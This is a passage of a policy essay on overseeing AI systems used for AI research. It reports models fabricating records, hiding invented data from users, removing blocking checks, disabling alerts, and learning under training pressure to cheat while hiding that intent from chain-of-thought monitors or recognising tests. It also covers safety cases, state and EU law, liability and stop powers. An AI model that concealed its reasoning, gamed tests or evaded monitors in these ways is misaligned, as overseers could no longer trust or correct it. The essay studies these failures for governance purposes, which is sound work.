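Written reasoning helps because it can show why a model did something. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied whether it will keep helping in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how well OpenAI's models can reason without writing anything down, an ability that lets a model leave out its real reasons. They also measured how far the models can control what they write, which lets a model write reasons that suit the reader.

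The researchers found that better pretraining and some changes in model design improve models' ability to reason without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over the reasoning they do write. The researchers acknowledge that measurements of these two abilities are imperfect proxies for what a monitor would miss, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This matters a good deal at OpenAI, which treats monitoring as a core part of its argument that training is safe.

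AI systems also produce more and more of the evidence. By August 2026, OpenAI had classifiers checking its models' internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passing anything suspicious to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

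People can't read everything that thousands of agents do, so there may be no alternative to automated checks. These checks also find real faults. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. But a grader that resembles the model it grades may have the same blind spots. If both come from the same base model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

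Even a well-documented incident can have an unclear cause. In one case inside OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. This appears to be a misunderstanding that clearer instructions might prevent, but a model trying to avoid monitoring could do the same thing and give the same explanation.

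Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a case that is harder to excuse, in which a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said models often followed such instructions to conceal mistakes. It also said its six reports didn't show how common the behaviour was, which someone deciding on a pause would want to know.

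### The ways to repair a model

Staff can train the same model further, go back to an earlier version, or start a new training run from the base model.

Further training is usually the quickest way to keep a model's abilities. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI repaired its model for long tasks after suspending the model's internal use. The model had acted in ways that staff didn't want and existing tests had missed, so OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and looked for a cause.

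Part of the cause was that OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well as a task went on. When the company trained the model to remember them, it kept to them for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a few of the episodes in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One important strength of the repair is that the researchers found a mechanism and fixed it. The replay is less convincing because it used known failures, which are the easiest to catch, since OpenAI had learned from them what to look for.

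Rolling back to an earlier version is attractive if the fault is new. For instance, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor. But the earlier version may have the same fault in a form nobody noticed, especially if it went through similar training. Staff can check by giving both versions the new test.

Retraining from the base model, which OpenAI hopes to do for GPT-6.1 Astra, discards whatever the later stages of training taught. It only helps if the new training differs from the old. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes back to an older base model to build Safer-1, but trains it in largely the same environments, and it is misaligned too. Safer-1 is still an improvement because it reasons in readable English, so the researchers can see what is wrong with it. But it multiplies the pace of research by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

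| Repair | What it can remove | What it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the same model | A fault whose cause staff understand | A hidden form of the fault |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that appeared since then | Older faults; the suspect model's code and data |
| New run from the base model | Habits from the later stages of training | Faults from pretraining, or from training environments that staff reuse |

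A company could also start again from pretraining, which costs the most. That would make sense if the fault came from the pretraining data, or if nobody could find its source and the model was about to take on much more responsibility.

### How retraining can hide a fault

Training strengthens whatever earns a good score. If a grader penalises a model each time it catches the model cheating, the model can score better by cheating less or by cheating in ways the grader doesn't catch. The grader can't tell these apart, so the training rewards both. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Training will favour honest behaviour if it is easier to learn, but on a hard task cheating may be the model's only way to get a good score.

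In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit early so that it seemed to pass its tests. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the instances of two common cheats when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model in training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training helped. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

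So the retraining removed the best means of noticing that it had failed. The experiment covered one kind of task and a model that is now old, so it doesn't show that all retraining ends this way, but it gives a good reason not to train on a signal used for monitoring. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported results from a more promising method. They trained models to read a short set of rules against deception and to reason about those rules before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task, in a wide range of tests that differed from the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

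A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests is substantial, and much better than an improvement only on the tests used in training. But some of the reduction may have occurred because the models recognized that they were being tested. The trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied how much of this awareness appeared in the reasoning, the models took more covert actions when less of it appeared. Hsu and Arnesen later found that simply mentioning an evaluation made no difference, but their result concerns warnings rather than deception, so the two findings can both be right. A covert action rate of 0.4% is also not necessarily small for a model that takes millions of actions while it builds its successor.

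In August 2026 researchers reported that automated AI researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. If AI can do this reliably, a company could try many more repairs during a short pause than its staff could alone. But someone has to identify a failure before anyone can mitigate it, so the result is weak evidence about faults that nobody has found. Mitigating a failure also may not remove its cause. And an automated researcher that tries hundreds of repairs and keeps the one with the best score may choose the repair that best hides the fault, which is also a risk in training itself.

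An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose retraining has a 50% chance of removing the cause of a fault and a 50% chance of only teaching the model to pass the original test. The model passes that test either way, so after it passes, the chance of a hidden fault is still 50%.

Now suppose staff use a fresh test that catches 70% of hidden faults and that a sound model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it still has a fault is

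(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%.

A second fresh, independent test lowers the figure to about 8%. But if the model recognises most tests, so each one catches only 20% of hidden faults, the figure is 44% after one test and 39% after two. Real tests are also rarely independent, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise others like it.

The company in the opening example, whose model edited tests, should therefore look for an explanation that predicts when the editing happens, as well as a clean result on the test that exposed the problem. If a badly worded instruction caused the editing, it should stop when staff change the instruction and return when they change it back. The company should also keep some tests out of training and watch the model do limited work. If nobody can explain the fault, retraining that makes it disappear isn't enough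 to justify putting the model back in charge of most experiments, though it might be enough for work that people check line by line.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Companies need some way to bring all this evidence together, and many researchers have proposed the safety case. Google DeepMind already requires safety cases at certain capability levels, and other industries have long used them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as covering a system's deployment in a given context, so an argument that a model is safe to sell as a chatbot doesn't show that it is safe to use for training the next model.

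*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment. It argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk.

In the opening example, the main claim might be that the model can safely go back to running experiments for a month. The company would have to break this into smaller claims, for example that it has found the cause of the editing, that its monitors would catch a recurrence, and that staff could undo any damage before the next training run. It would have to give evidence for each claim and list what could make it false. The third claim would probably fail, since the run starts in nine days. A committee can spot this weakness much more easily in a structured argument than in a general assurance that the model has improved.

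OpenAI adopted a version of this during its September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't face in the same way. OpenAI resumed training three days later, so it presumably relied on something less than a full safety case.

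The guidelines are quite specific. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers:

- clean their training data so that it doesn't reward cheating, with people checking some of it by hand;
- track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress;
- keep agents' records in storage that nobody can edit afterwards;
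- have monitors that alert a person on call and automatically pause a run.

The threshold for test recognition is a good idea, but a developer under time pressure could train a model to stop mentioning tests, which would lower the measured rate without making the model less able to recognise them. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment, where a model would do the research.

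In November OpenAI partly filled this gap, reporting that it had introduced safety cases in addition to the reviews it requires before internal use and release. It relies mostly on isolation and monitoring while a model is in training, when its alignment is least certain, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. That order is sensible, but it means OpenAI must rely more on evidence of alignment, the least reliable kind, as the model gains more freedom. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the September guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put the field "miles ahead of where we are today".

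Requiring a safety case also shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue. In *AI 2027*, they only have to say that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. If the company needed a good safety case to continue, inconclusive evidence would be a reason not to.

OpenAI already applies the stricter rule in one narrow setting. According to Help Net Security, when a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because staff know what to do even when nobody knows what happened. But they may not follow it. OpenAI had the rule in August, and its staff still didn't stop the September training run within 30 minutes.

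Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed something similar for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each set level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce these requirements.

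They would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more capable without reaching the next level.

Developers can bear the burden of showing that a system is safe enough, even though nobody can prove a complicated system safe. A safety case only has to show acceptable risk for a stated use, which answers the objection that the burden would stop research for good while a rival with a lower standard carried on. The standard can also depend on what would happen if the safety case were wrong. Staff might accept fairly thin evidence before letting a suspect model write code that people review, but they should want much more before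 letting it train a successor, because that step is hard to undo.

A more troubling objection is that safety cases can become a formality. The developer writes the case and usually judges it, and AI may soon write most of it. In an imagined argument in *AI 2027*, one person calls the safety cases convincing and the other points out that superintelligent AIs wrote them. Outside assessors could help. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will check four claims that bear on OpenAI's safety cases, including one about whether training rewarded models for subverting oversight.

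### Should AI systems have a say?

If AI systems collect the evidence and write the arguments, a company might eventually let them help make the decision. Axios reported on 25 November 2026, citing multiple sources, that people at Anthropic commonly accepted the idea that far more advanced AI could take over some human decision-making. Perfil's *Es absurdo* reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to attribute that view to him. He wrote that efficiency and safety don't justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and he compared government by AI to autocracy.

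HeadTopics' *Anthropic創設者がAI統治に関するAxios報道を反論* gives Axios's grounds. In a New York Times interview in February, Amodei spoke favourably about leaving some important decisions on life and safety to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentioned a possible future in which superintelligent AI distributes economic resources. Axios also interpreted recent remarks by Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang as criticism of Amodei's outlook, though neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

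This is weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic wants AI to decide whether its own training continues. The sources are anonymous and work in or around a very competitive industry, and mentioning a possible future isn't recommending it. Amodei's explicit denial should count for more than an inference from an old essay.

He also objected that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with automating particular tasks. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle the case of automated research. Approving the next training run can look like one more task in a company's workflow, but if the run could produce a system that people can't control, approving it is also a decision about everyone's future. A company could hand that decision to AI without meaning to let AI govern anything, by automating one approval after another.

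Giving AI a role has advantages, because it can read far more of the records than a committee can, works at the speed of the research, and has no money at stake. But a developer's model may still not be neutral. The company trained it, possibly in a way that favours the company's plans, and a misaligned model could have an interest in its own survival or in the design of its successor. People also can't hold a model responsible for a bad decision as they can a director. Altman and Brockman add that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. A committee that can't follow its AI adviser's reasons would already be in that position.

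It is easier to defend a narrower role in which an AI system has binding power only to pause work. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks can already pause a model's work, and a person then decides whether to resume. A faulty monitor could waste a lot of time or halt safety work that ought to continue, but people can reverse those mistakes. They may not be able to reverse a wrong decision to let a misaligned model continue.

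AI advisers could also help decide whether to restart, as long as they aren't copies of the suspect model. The company in the opening example could ask an older model and one from another developer to examine the raw logs without seeing each other's answers. Staff could then look more closely at any points where the two disagreed. The suspect model could also give its own account, and might well point out a mistake in the case against it. Staff should check that account against the records before relying on it.

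## What does the law make companies answer for?

No American AI statute requires a company to get a regulator's permission, or even give it reasons, before the company resumes using a suspect model for research. Companies do answer for such decisions in other ways, but mostly afterwards and often confidentially.

The law can hold a company to account in four main ways. It can require the company to give reasons for a decision beforehand, so that someone can object in time. It can require the company to disclose what it decided or what went wrong. It can let an outsider investigate by demanding records and questioning staff, whether or not the company agrees. And it can let a regulator or court impose a penalty or award compensation. AI laws rely most heavily on disclosure, and many of their duties begin only when a company offers a model to customers. Those duties may not apply to a model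 that only does research inside the company.

### California's SB 53

California's law came first, and the other states copied much of it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI policy, sets out duties for anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

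SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Two of the ten required topics concern internal use. The company must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. This is the closest the law comes to requiring a company to give reasons before it acts. But the company writes the framework itself, no official approves it, and the law doesn't define "extensively".

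The duty to follow the framework turns some of a company's promises into legal obligations, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the promises to delay appear only in the policy, breaking them might not breach this part of the law. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

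A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries. The developer must also publish a more detailed report with a new model, but only once it makes the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't require one.

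Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to defeat monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

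The best-known incidents of 2026 fit this definition poorly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but there is no report of injuries or of damage near $1 billion. California could argue that the models had deceived OpenAI, since the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, but it would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk. The September incident, in which a model slipped past a filter to question a chatbot, seems even less likely to qualify.

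The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required companies to publish their assessments of internal models, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill.

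### Who can warn the authorities?

An employee can tell officials about a dangerous decision that the company hasn't disclosed. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with power to investigate. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

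A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, which is a high standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

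The weakness is in whom SB 53 protects. Its special protection may not apply to the researcher who found the edited tests in the opening example if that researcher works on improving training. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but resuming research with a suspect model may be dangerous without being illegal. The legislature also removed contractors from SB 53's protection, and outside evaluators who work inside a company would probably be unprotected too, unless the company employed them. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for going to the press.

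### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53, with the same size thresholds and the same two topics on internal use. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it occurred, a much shorter deadline than SB 53's. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act has no whistleblower section.

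More importantly, New York's act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this with California, which gave its agency no such broad power. The office could perhaps require companies to report that they had resumed research after a serious fault. OpenAI publicly disclosed its October restart three weeks after the fact, so such a rule would be useful even if the reports stayed confidential. The act does not appear to let the office forbid a restart.

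Developers also need New York's agreement to submit the summaries on internal use on any schedule other than quarterly. DWT advises large developers to consider negotiating a less frequent schedule, which is ordinary legal advice. But a model can finish training and start work on its successor within three months, so less frequent summaries would be nearly useless for intervening.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's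 report.

The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of them have been given enough power. At Anthropic, that could mean examining whether the Responsible Scaling Officer can really refuse the chief executive. But the audit tests compliance with Illinois's requirements, and the company decides much of what they require by writing its own framework, so an auditor could find that a company had followed a weak framework perfectly. An annual audit would also arrive late, because new models now follow one another so quickly.

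Illinois's act is otherwise similar to the earlier state acts. It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, sets the same maximum fines as New York's and protects whistleblowers much as California's does. Neither New York's act nor Illinois's lets injured people sue for a breach of the act itself.

California passed two more laws on auditing in 2026, but neither requires anyone to hire an auditor. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 governs organisations that assess AI models, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the SB 813 scheme as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The laws would help a company choose a competent auditor if it is already willing to let outsiders check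 its internal research.

These state laws may not last. DWT warns that New York's and California's laws are likely targets of a federal executive order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal research?

The EU has much larger fines, but it is unclear whether its AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question and sets out the provisions that support each reading.

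The act applies to companies that put AI systems "into service" in the EU, which can include a company's own use. It also applies to organisations based in the EU that use AI systems, and to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use the systems' output. It would therefore be fairly easy to apply the act to a developer that ran its research model from a European office. If the developer worked only in California, anyone trying to apply the act might have to argue that the successor model is itself an output of the research model, and that people in the EU use it.

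However, the act has two exceptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a system or model before anyone markets it or puts it into service. The act's preamble adds that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights.

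Pistillo argues that the provisions can fit together once their meanings are settled. The better reading may depend on separating the model that does the research from the successor it is building. The successor is still in development, so Article 2(8) plausibly excludes it. The research model is already in use, and its purpose is hard to call solely scientific if that purpose is to help build next year's commercial product. Building the successor also looks essential to the company's products. But a company could reasonably answer that designing and testing AI models is what "research and development" means, and a court might agree.

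The act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models support wider coverage, because they require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Pistillo notes that the EU's code of practice for these models also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A provider could therefore have to assess that ability in a model it sells, even if the law doesn't cover an internal model that already automates research.

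Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with access that may include its source code, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

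The Commission therefore has investigative powers that the California, New York and Illinois laws mostly don't provide. Its powers to restrict a model concern the European market, so it's unclear whether it could order a company in San Francisco to stop an internal experiment. It might still have influence if the company wanted to keep selling in Europe.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
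|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main dates** | In force since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Framework and audits from January 2028 | Enforcement of model rules since August 2026 |
| **Internal research** | Framework and confidential summaries | Framework and confidential summaries | Framework, confidential summaries and annual audit | Disputed |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
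| **Whistleblowers** | Safety staff | No section of its own | Safety staff | EU whistleblower directive |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The three states also require notice within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent danger to someone.

### Negligence and product liability

People harmed by an AI company can also sue under older law. In a negligence case, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable care caused their injury. Negligence law has no exception for internal research, so the company could be liable even if it never sold the model.

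American judges have a simple way to think about reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion, and continuing carries a 1% chance of a $200 billion accident. The expected harm from continuing is $2 billion, so the company ought to pause. But suppose the company could pay victims at most $100 billion, and they had only a 50% chance of proving what caused the accident. The company would then expect to pay 1% × 50% × $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. It would save money by continuing, although a court would call the decision careless.

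Victims could find it very difficult to prove what caused their harm. If a suspect model hid a flaw in its successor, they might have to trace the harm through several training runs using records that the company holds. Lawsuits are one of the stronger means of investigation because they can force the company to hand over those records, but they usually come only after someone has been harmed. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

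A company can't necessarily excuse itself by showing that its competitors took the same risk. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry could be careless. A company might still persuade a jury that pausing was unreasonable or would have made no difference by arguing that its competitors would have continued anyway.

Under product liability, victims in some cases don't have to prove carelessness, because even a careful seller can be responsible for a defective product. This law fits a faulty model sold to customers much better than one used only inside the company. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI had not sold the models that did the damage to anyone. If an internal model put a hidden flaw in a successor and the company sold that successor, its customers might have a product claim, and the earlier decision to continue would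 become evidence.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe made payment impossible. This would help if a fault caused smaller accidents first, but not if the first serious accident was irreversible. Courts might also struggle to estimate how close a smaller accident had come to catastrophe.

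According to thezvi, Amodei opposes any law that would weaken tort liability, which includes liability for negligence. He thinks companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. But he says liability alone isn't enough. He is probably right on both points, since the threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful but doesn't let anyone outside the company prevent a restart.

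### Directors' duties

Anthropic and the main OpenAI company are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must weigh shareholders' interests, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects. They can therefore choose a costly pause without having to show that it will raise profits.

The same duty does little to force a pause that directors don't want. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, and shareholders of a listed company can sue only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts will generally accept a decision that was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgement could approve it. Under Delaware law, owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking this balance, so the law largely excuses the conflict that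 might matter most in a decision about pausing.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty, which is to put the mission first on safety and security questions. Two attorneys general negotiated that condition, so a public official has a better basis for objecting than at an ordinary public benefit corporation. The official would still need to know that a disputed restart was happening.

Directors of any Delaware corporation must also make a good-faith effort to oversee its most serious risks. After the two 737 Max crashes, shareholders accused Boeing's directors of having no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. A judge let the case proceed in 2021, and it settled for $237.5 million, years after the crashes. Shareholders bring such claims on the company's behalf, so insurers paid the money to Boeing and none of it went to the victims' families. The case gives directors of AI companies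 a good reason to insist that warnings about suspect models reach the board. But a board that received a warning, discussed it and made a bad decision in good faith would be much harder to sue than one that had never arranged to receive such warnings.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer-protection law. An FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. An inquiry is not an accusation and can end without any action.

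The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, so it could learn why a company resumed work, which the state summaries might never include. Its general powers cover deceptive and unfair practices, so it would have the clearest case if a company had misled customers about its safeguards. A risky research decision that the company had said nothing about would be harder to challenge under consumer law.

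The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general statute it enforces. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company later violates that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order on privacy. An order requiring an AI company to keep certain safeguards could be powerful, but it would probably apply to later dangerous decisions rather than the one that led to the inquiry.

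### Could a court order a company to stop?

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a judge can grant one before harm occurs. To get an early injunction in a US federal court, a claimant normally has to show that they are likely to win, that without the order they would probably suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. The harm a misaligned research system could cause fits the requirement of irreparable harm well. But the claimant would still need evidence that the harm was likely, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

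SB 53 lets a judge protect a whistleblower's job with an injunction, but it has no similar provision for stopping a model. California's attorney general might try to use general business law to stop one.

Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues in *The Law of Stop* that a power to stop AI needs much more than a technical off switch. Someone must have the authority to use the switch, and the law must settle what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. Perez thinks existing law fits AI agents badly because many parties share control over them. A stop in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere, and the system may try to get around the order. If a judge ordered a company to stop a research model, copies might keep running in a cloud provider's data centre, or tasks the model had already started might continue without it.

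Perez tested the theory on about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, which two language models from different companies classified under rules fixed in advance. Nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained in the analysis. When a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The language models may have misjudged some cases, and reported incidents will miss most of what happens inside companies, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often companies stop their own research systems.

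Perez's legal survey is more direct evidence. Of forty AI laws and other governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, Perez finds that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may resume. Preservation is especially important for a suspect research model, because the company might retrain it in good faith without keeping a copy of the original. Investigators could not then test what had been wrong with it.

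Governments can sometimes use other laws instead. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted use inside the company, although its purpose was not to control automated research. Because Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing safeguards had prompted the order, and Anthropic restored access by 1 July after training a filter to block that method.

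Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a clear statutory process based on technical facts. The objection is fair, because a badly justified stop can also do damage. Perez would address both unsafe deployments and badly justified stops by requiring companies to keep the means to stop their systems, giving authorities emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure, and giving supervisors and independent evaluators access to the evidence.

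People who have authority may not use it. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. OpenAI's staff likewise had authority over the September training run but were slow to stop it.

### A company resumes after a warning

Suppose the company in the opening example is in San Francisco, has an office in New York where staff also use the model, and earns more than $500 million a year. In March 2027 it stops using the model that edited its tests, retrains it for ten days and starts using it again. A safety researcher has warned in writing that nobody found the cause. In June, agents running on the model escape their test environment and shut down a hospital's network, and two patients die.

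By the time a company restarts a model, it must have published a framework that describes how it reviews risks before extensive internal use. If the framework promises a new review after a suspected fault, the company must carry one out. If the framework makes no such promise, neither California nor New York clearly requires written reasons for the restart. The company should include any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use in its next confidential summary to each state, which may come weeks after the restart.

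The company must also decide whether the test editing was a critical safety incident. If the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. If the staff sincerely conclude that the editing was a bug, they will probably report nothing. The researcher who wrote the warning could report to California's attorney general, and would have legal protection if managing such risks is part of the job.

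After the deaths, both states learn of the loss of control, because one that causes death is clearly a critical safety incident. If patients are still in danger, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public will probably hear about the deaths from the hospital, journalists or a lawsuit, because the state reports are confidential and the annual summaries leave out companies' names. Illinois's first compulsory audit is still at least six months away. The European Commission might demand documents, but the company could dispute whether the EU's rules covered the model.

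Neither California nor New York can fine the company simply for resuming. Either state can seek a fine if the company reported late, made misleading statements about the risk or broke its own framework. If it did all three, the maximum would be $3 million in California. In New York, it would be $7 million if the state counted them as one first violation and two later ones.

**Lawsuits.** The patients' families and the hospital could sue for negligence. The warning and the pause would help them show that the company knew of a danger. The company would answer that it had retrained and tested the model, and it might blame the hospital's security. A product liability claim would be weaker because the company hadn't sold the model to anyone. Shareholders could sue the directors, especially if the board had no system for hearing such warnings, but any money they won would normally go to the company.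 The families could also sue the chief executive for personally approving the restart, though the company or its insurer would usually pay.

The researcher's written warning might be the most important evidence in the families' case, but neither state's AI law required anyone at the company to write it.

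## Can outside evaluators check these decisions?

An outside evaluator working inside that company could read the researcher's warning before the restart and ask who had answered it. By December 2026, six people from METR could do something like this at Anthropic. OpenAI had agreed to let in staff from four outside organisations, on much narrower terms than Sam Altman had promised in September. None of these evaluators can stop a company from resuming work.

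### What an embedded evaluator would do

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and also watches how it trains, uses and makes decisions about its models. In his September essay, Amodei gave these evaluators three jobs: to check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and promises, to report incidents, and to help assess the alignment of its models and training process. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the permissions of an internal risk team, according to The Indian Express.

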